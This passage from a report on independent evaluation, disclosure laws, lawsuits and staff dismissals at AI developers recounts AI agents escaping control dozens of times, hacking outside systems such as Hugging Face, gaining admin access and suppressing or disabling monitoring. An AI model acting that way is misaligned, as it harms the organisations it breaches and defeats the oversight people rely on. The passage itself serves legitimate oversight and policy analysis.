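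OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a broader METR assessment of its monitors, but the two have not settled the scope. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to hold a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence decisions to release models. If this goes ahead, outsiders may learn whether a bad result ever delays a launch.

### Criticism of OpenAI's terms, and its reply

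Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious concern would probably keep quiet.

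Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research team, and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these terms come from the announcements themselves. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said that the company was retreating from Altman's promise.

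The most serious criticism is that the projects are too narrow. Thezvi points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's first project covers a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed something broader. An assessor studying one training run would probably not have noticed that the monitors were off in the cyber evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

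OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking its main safety claims.

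This defence has some merit. A specialist with a well-defined question may learn more in six weeks than a generalist would by wandering around the company, and Anthropic also started with one person and a few monitors. OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements may well satisfy that voluntary accord, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls. But they don't provide employee-like access, because an employee can normally read internal messages and talk to colleagues without permission.

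Goodfire's role also differs from an independent reviewer's because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Thezvi likens this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check.

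### An evaluator that is also a business partner

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. As of October, the evaluation was at an early stage. Anthropic planned for it to include testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended.

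Auditors are commonly paid by the companies they review, and they can still review honestly. The joint business is a greater concern, because a harsh report could hurt sales of a product that Accenture also profits from. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled standards for funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

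METR is in a better position, though it still partly depends on the developers. METR's *Featured Research* says that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies give it free access and tokens (units of model use), which it also uses in its research and engineering. It cannot do the assessments without the companies' cooperation. METR admitted that its relationships influenced its May report, which shows that a reviewer can be under pressure even if nobody pays it.

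Outsiders can detect some of this pressure from published reports. If Accenture publishes findings that are clearly awkward for Anthropic, its commercial ties will matter less. If all its reports are favourable, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the practices were good or the reviewer was lenient, unless someone without such ties examines the same practices.

### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

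From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's development of new ones. When models improve faster, a company has less time to prepare safeguards for each one. The size of the speedup also affects whether Anthropic has crossed the AI research threshold in its policy.

METR published its report on November 5. According to passages thezvi quotes, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and training efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews. It withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered the material too sensitive.

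METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

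The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had also doubted the lower estimates in its own survey of 349 technical workers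 earlier in the year, in which the median worker reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. This is lower than METR's estimate but well within METR's range, so the two are compatible. Infobae reports that METR reached a higher figure because it included unreleased models, which an outsider could not have done without confidential access.

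A more serious disagreement concerns Anthropic's August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace. METR read the public and private versions of the August report and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

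METR's doubling does not by itself contradict Anthropic's statement, because it compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, not with the pace it would have without AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributed 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the old pace. Without that contribution, the pace would be about 1.18 times the old one, so AI has sped up the work by a factor of 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. This estimate is rough because both inputs are uncertain and AI was already helping before October 2025. METR's complaint must therefore rest on more than the headline figure, but the public can't see enough of the evidence to judge it.

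Anthropic had the right to redact any unpublished information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

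Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would help competitors and show others how to go faster. He also said the study was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators.

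The case for secrecy is stronger here than in most cases, because evidence about what speeds up AI research also shows others how to speed it up. But Anthropic could show the same material to a second group of evaluators and let them publish whether they agree with METR. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's reading of ambiguous data.

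Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A doubled pace is not enough to meet the policy's test, however, because the trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy. If Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold, the policy will require outside review of significantly redacted risk reports.

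### Seven questions to ask about a review

Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices a developer and its evaluators have to make. Their case for embedded assessments rests partly on two short engagements and on practice in other industries, so their recommendations are still largely untested in AI. But they are a good checklist for anyone arranging or reading a review.

1. **What can the evaluators examine?** The paper recommends covering at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of models throughout their development and use. For monitoring, evaluators should ask which work the monitors cover, what they catch and what staff do with the alerts.
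2. **How do they get information?** They should have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. If the company refuses a request, it should give the evaluators its reasons.
3. **How long do they stay?** Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, because a developer's practices can change soon after a visit. A fixed period can also be too short, as OpenAI found when it had to extend the two-day Hugging Face investigation.
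4. **Who decides when they come?** A review can take place when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events or unannounced. Serious incidents and material changes should lead to a targeted investigation. Unannounced visits would be best for finding out whether a safeguard is running on an ordinary day.
5. **What have both sides agreed beforehand?** The terms should cover access, security, the evaluators' independence and their legal protection. Evaluators have a weaker position if they have to negotiate these after finding something.
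6. **What will the public learn?** The paper recommends a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive details but not criticism, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The October summary on OpenAI's monitoring fell well short of this.
7. **Whom do the evaluators tell about a serious problem?** A senior employee should be responsible for responding. If the response is inadequate, the evaluators should be able to go to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to the government. The company should also publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress.

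The last question could have mattered a great deal at OpenAI in early July, when the leaders responsible for incident response had not heard about the agents' message board. An embedded evaluator who noticed the messages would have needed a way to reach those leaders, and someone else to go to if the leaders let the work continue.

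## What laws, lawsuits and staff bring into the open

Outside evaluators work inside AI developers by invitation, on terms the company accepts. Laws and courts can compel a company to hand over information it would rather keep private, and employees can reveal it without the company's agreement. But where the law requires developers to publish information, it is mostly about their written policies. Information about their daily practice goes mainly to officials, who generally keep it confidential.

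### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Roughly, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

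The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 come later.

| Duty | Who sees the result | When | Practice or text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: revised framework, with a justification | The public | Within 30 days of a material modification | Text |
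| SB 53: report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | Practice, after a serious failure |
| SB 53: summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Practice, as the developer describes it |
| EU Code: updated framework, with a changelog | The European Commission's AI Office | Within five business days | Text |
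| EU Code: review of the framework and of how well the developer followed it | The AI Office | At least every twelve months | Both |
| RAISE Act: report of a safety incident | New York State | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Practice, after a serious failure |
| SB 315: independent audit | The auditor | Annually from 2028 | Depends on what the auditor examines |

A developer can change its practice without triggering any of the legal duties that apply to the text of its safety framework. For example, if the framework never mentioned sandboxes, the developer could stop checking them without having to publish anything.

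SB 53's incident reports come closer to daily practice, but the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require harm: injury or death after someone tampers with or steals model weights, injury or death after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to be hiding from people, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

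The EU Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the attack better. But OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal use. OpenAI's incident plan defines incidents more broadly than the law does, so its internal list of incidents should be longer than any regulator's.

The summaries of risk from internal use are more promising, because they are the only regular reports SB 53 requires about work before release. But the developer decides what to assess and writes the summary, and California exempts both these summaries and the incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymised incident totals, but the law covers so few companies that the state may have to keep the totals vague to avoid identifying them.

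The EU's yearly review requires more of developers, because a company that has signed the Code must tell the AI Office when it failed to follow its own framework, and why. Anthropic voluntarily published a similar account in 2024, when it disclosed its late tests and missing elicitation, but a review under the Code goes to the AI Office.

These duties also apply only to the framework a company has designated for legal purposes, which may not be the one outsiders usually read. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework and says its better-known Preparedness Framework covers practices that can go beyond what the law requires. It could probably rewrite the Preparedness Framework, as it promised to do in August, without justifying the changes under SB 53. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, with a changelog covering four versions. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn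 the three earlier texts, so readers can see the company's account of its changes but can't check that account.

### Justifying a revision and listing its changes

Suppose a framework commits a company to testing each model every three months, using an outside evaluator, and pausing training if a test is late. The company then replaces all three commitments with a promise to test "regularly". It could justify the revision in one sentence by saying that a flexible schedule gives staff time for more thorough tests.

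A list of the changes would show that the company has dropped the fixed interval, that it no longer has to use an outside evaluator, and that a late test no longer leads to a pause. The justification may be honest, but readers could not infer the second and third changes from it.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it makes a "material modification" to its framework, but not a list of the changes. The law doesn't define that term, so the developer initially judges whether it has to publish anything. The EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy that with a general line about making its requirements less prescriptive.

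Zhu found that developers often leave changes out of their accounts of revisions, and proposes requiring them to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment. Readers could then check the list against the text. The AI Office could start comparing versions without a new law, because the companies that signed the Code already send it each one.

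Zhu's evidence that the existing duty has failed is weak. On the strict reading, developers left 60% of material changes unannounced in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, and some of the documents, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, aren't the ones their developers designated for SB 53. The wording of the laws supports the proposal better, because it plainly allows a company to explain a revision without identifying its parts.

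Zhu also says a redline would satisfy the duty automatically. But a redline doesn't label changes as stronger or weaker, and in the one redlined revision Zhu traced, it was unclear which label fit two of the five material changes. Companies and their critics will also disagree about this. For example, Anthropic defended its longer testing interval as an improvement, but a critic could call it a weakening. The law could avoid much of this argument by requiring the old and new wording of each changed commitment side by side, along with the redline.

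Even a perfect list would cover only the text, so nobody would have learned from it that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers weren't running on its contractors' chats.

### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

An audit could have found that lapse, depending on what the auditor checked. Financial auditors distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it operated throughout the year. An auditor who checked only the design would have seen that Anthropic had classifiers and a policy for using them, while one who checked the operation would have sampled traffic from different sources and found some that had not gone through the classifiers.

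SB 315's annual audits will be most useful if they check how controls operate, a check SB 53 doesn't require. Developers can revise a policy several times a year, so an auditor would have to decide which version to apply to each month's records.

The White House accord promises something similar sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. According to NDTV Profit, it covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor of internal controls should want to see records of when monitors were running, which alerts they raised and what staff did about them. But the accord gives the auditor no legal power to demand these records, so what the auditor sees will depend largely on its contract with the company, and what the public learns probably will too.

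### California's case against OpenAI

A state attorney general can demand a company's records without its agreement. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on November 16.

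International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the suit's two claims. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. No court has ruled on either claim.

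The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while testing and training models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and let agents gain administrator-level access to its own critical systems. OpenAI had already published much of this in its technical report. The main difference is that the complaint blames what it describes as a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, while OpenAI had blamed a rare combination of events.

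The complaint doesn't quite match OpenAI's account on at least one point. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says its responders found evidence of the attack while investigating a separate alert.

Three allegations add something new about internal practice. The first is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Casar, who unlike the attorney general was asking by letter, didn't get a similar count from Anthropic. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But OpenAI reported these cases itself, and International Business Times UK cautions that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a definition, a period and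 a number of runs, nobody can turn the figure into a rate or compare it with Anthropic's four break-ins.

The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If the case gets far enough, a court could compare those policies with what staff did. Outsiders can't make that comparison for a published framework.

Finally, the state alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages that described selected incidents only in general terms. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Withholding those details would be hard to reconcile with the disclosure policy OpenAI had published on September 16.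 Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI promised in that policy to err on the side of transparency even when it was unsure an incident was significant.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI developer has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. Anthropic's break-ins support his first point, but a shared problem doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. His statement about cooperation doesn't show what OpenAI gave the state.

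The Associated Press also reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent deceived OpenAI to do this, the case might meet SB 53's fourth definition of an incident. The public wouldn't know whether OpenAI had filed a report.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently. An order to change its practices would affect how OpenAI works much more than these penalties, especially if it required regular reports.

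While the case continues, the state can also demand internal documents and question staff under oath. The answers might show why OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 and who knew what at the time. But the process could take years, and judges often let companies file sensitive evidence under seal. A settlement could end the case before the public sees any of the evidence.

### Other suits and inquiries

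In November, four advocacy groups drew up a separate complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It cites news coverage for these incidents, so they were already public. The groups could add little about the companies' internal practices unless a court ordered disclosure.

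The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can demand documents during an investigation. Reuters reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC generally keeps these documents confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case or publishes its findings.

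Parliamentary hearings, such as Australia's, produce public answers, usually much sooner than a lawsuit would. Australian legislators have their own reason to ask, since California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. But a witness can answer in general terms, and legislators may lack the internal records needed to challenge the answer.

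CyberScoop reports that METR told the US Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. This is useful evidence about practice across the industry because METR is independent and had seen some of these systems from the inside.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says that "talking to METR was my job", and that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

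Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni says the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials.

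OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI's research leaders say the breach went beyond what the letter described, in a note quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They deny that the company has ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and say it forgives good-faith mistakes. They also agree with the researchers that developers need an industry-wide commitment to ensure their most advanced models can be monitored.

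Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both sides agree that the dispute involved the handling of information, but they disagree about whether the researchers went beyond what their work allowed. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it could explain its rule without discussing the three cases, for example by publishing a list of what staff may tell METR without asking first.

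Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company signed a new agreement with METR in November, but for a narrower project than METR had proposed.

Wang said that remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders. This is plausible, but she is a party to the dispute, and neither side has published evidence of how many colleagues now keep quiet. Employees who don't know what is allowed will probably be more cautious than the rules require. This could also weaken embedded assessments, because evaluators depend on staff to mention problems that the records don't show.

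SB 53 would give limited protection in a case like this. It covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. The permitted recipients don't include outside evaluators such as METR. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

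Employees can reveal a change in practice earlier than any other source because they may see it on the day it happens. They are also the least systematic source, since a disclosure depends on who noticed the change and whether that person would risk their job. Officials can use staff reports to decide which records to demand.

### When a duty to disclose discourages records

Disclosure requirements can also lead companies to record less. OpenAI reported in October that its agents could disable monitoring, and in November California used that report against the company. A cautious lawyer at another developer might now advise staff to discuss such findings by phone rather than in writing.

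SB 53 creates some of the same incentives. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that carries out fewer assessments has less to summarise. The 15 days for reporting an incident start when the company discovers it, so a company that doesn't look hard for incidents will have fewer to report. A large developer can also face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write one that is easy to comply with.

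The strength of these effects is hard to judge, because the evidence would be records that nobody made. The effects haven't stopped disclosure altogether. OpenAI published its long technical report in August, when it must have expected investigations, though the incident was already public by then.

One remedy is to require developers to keep certain records, so that a missing record is itself a violation. A law could require them to log every serious monitoring alert, who reviewed it, what that person decided and when. Existing rules only partly do this. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, and the EU Code has companies keep technical documentation on their models for ten.

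Lawmakers can also protect candid analysis without hiding the facts. A 2005 US law lets hospitals send reports on medical errors to approved safety organisations, and courts generally can't use those reports against the hospitals. The law doesn't protect patients' original medical records, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. A similar rule for AI could protect a team's written analysis of why it let a test run continue, while leaving the run's logs and the time of each decision available to a court.
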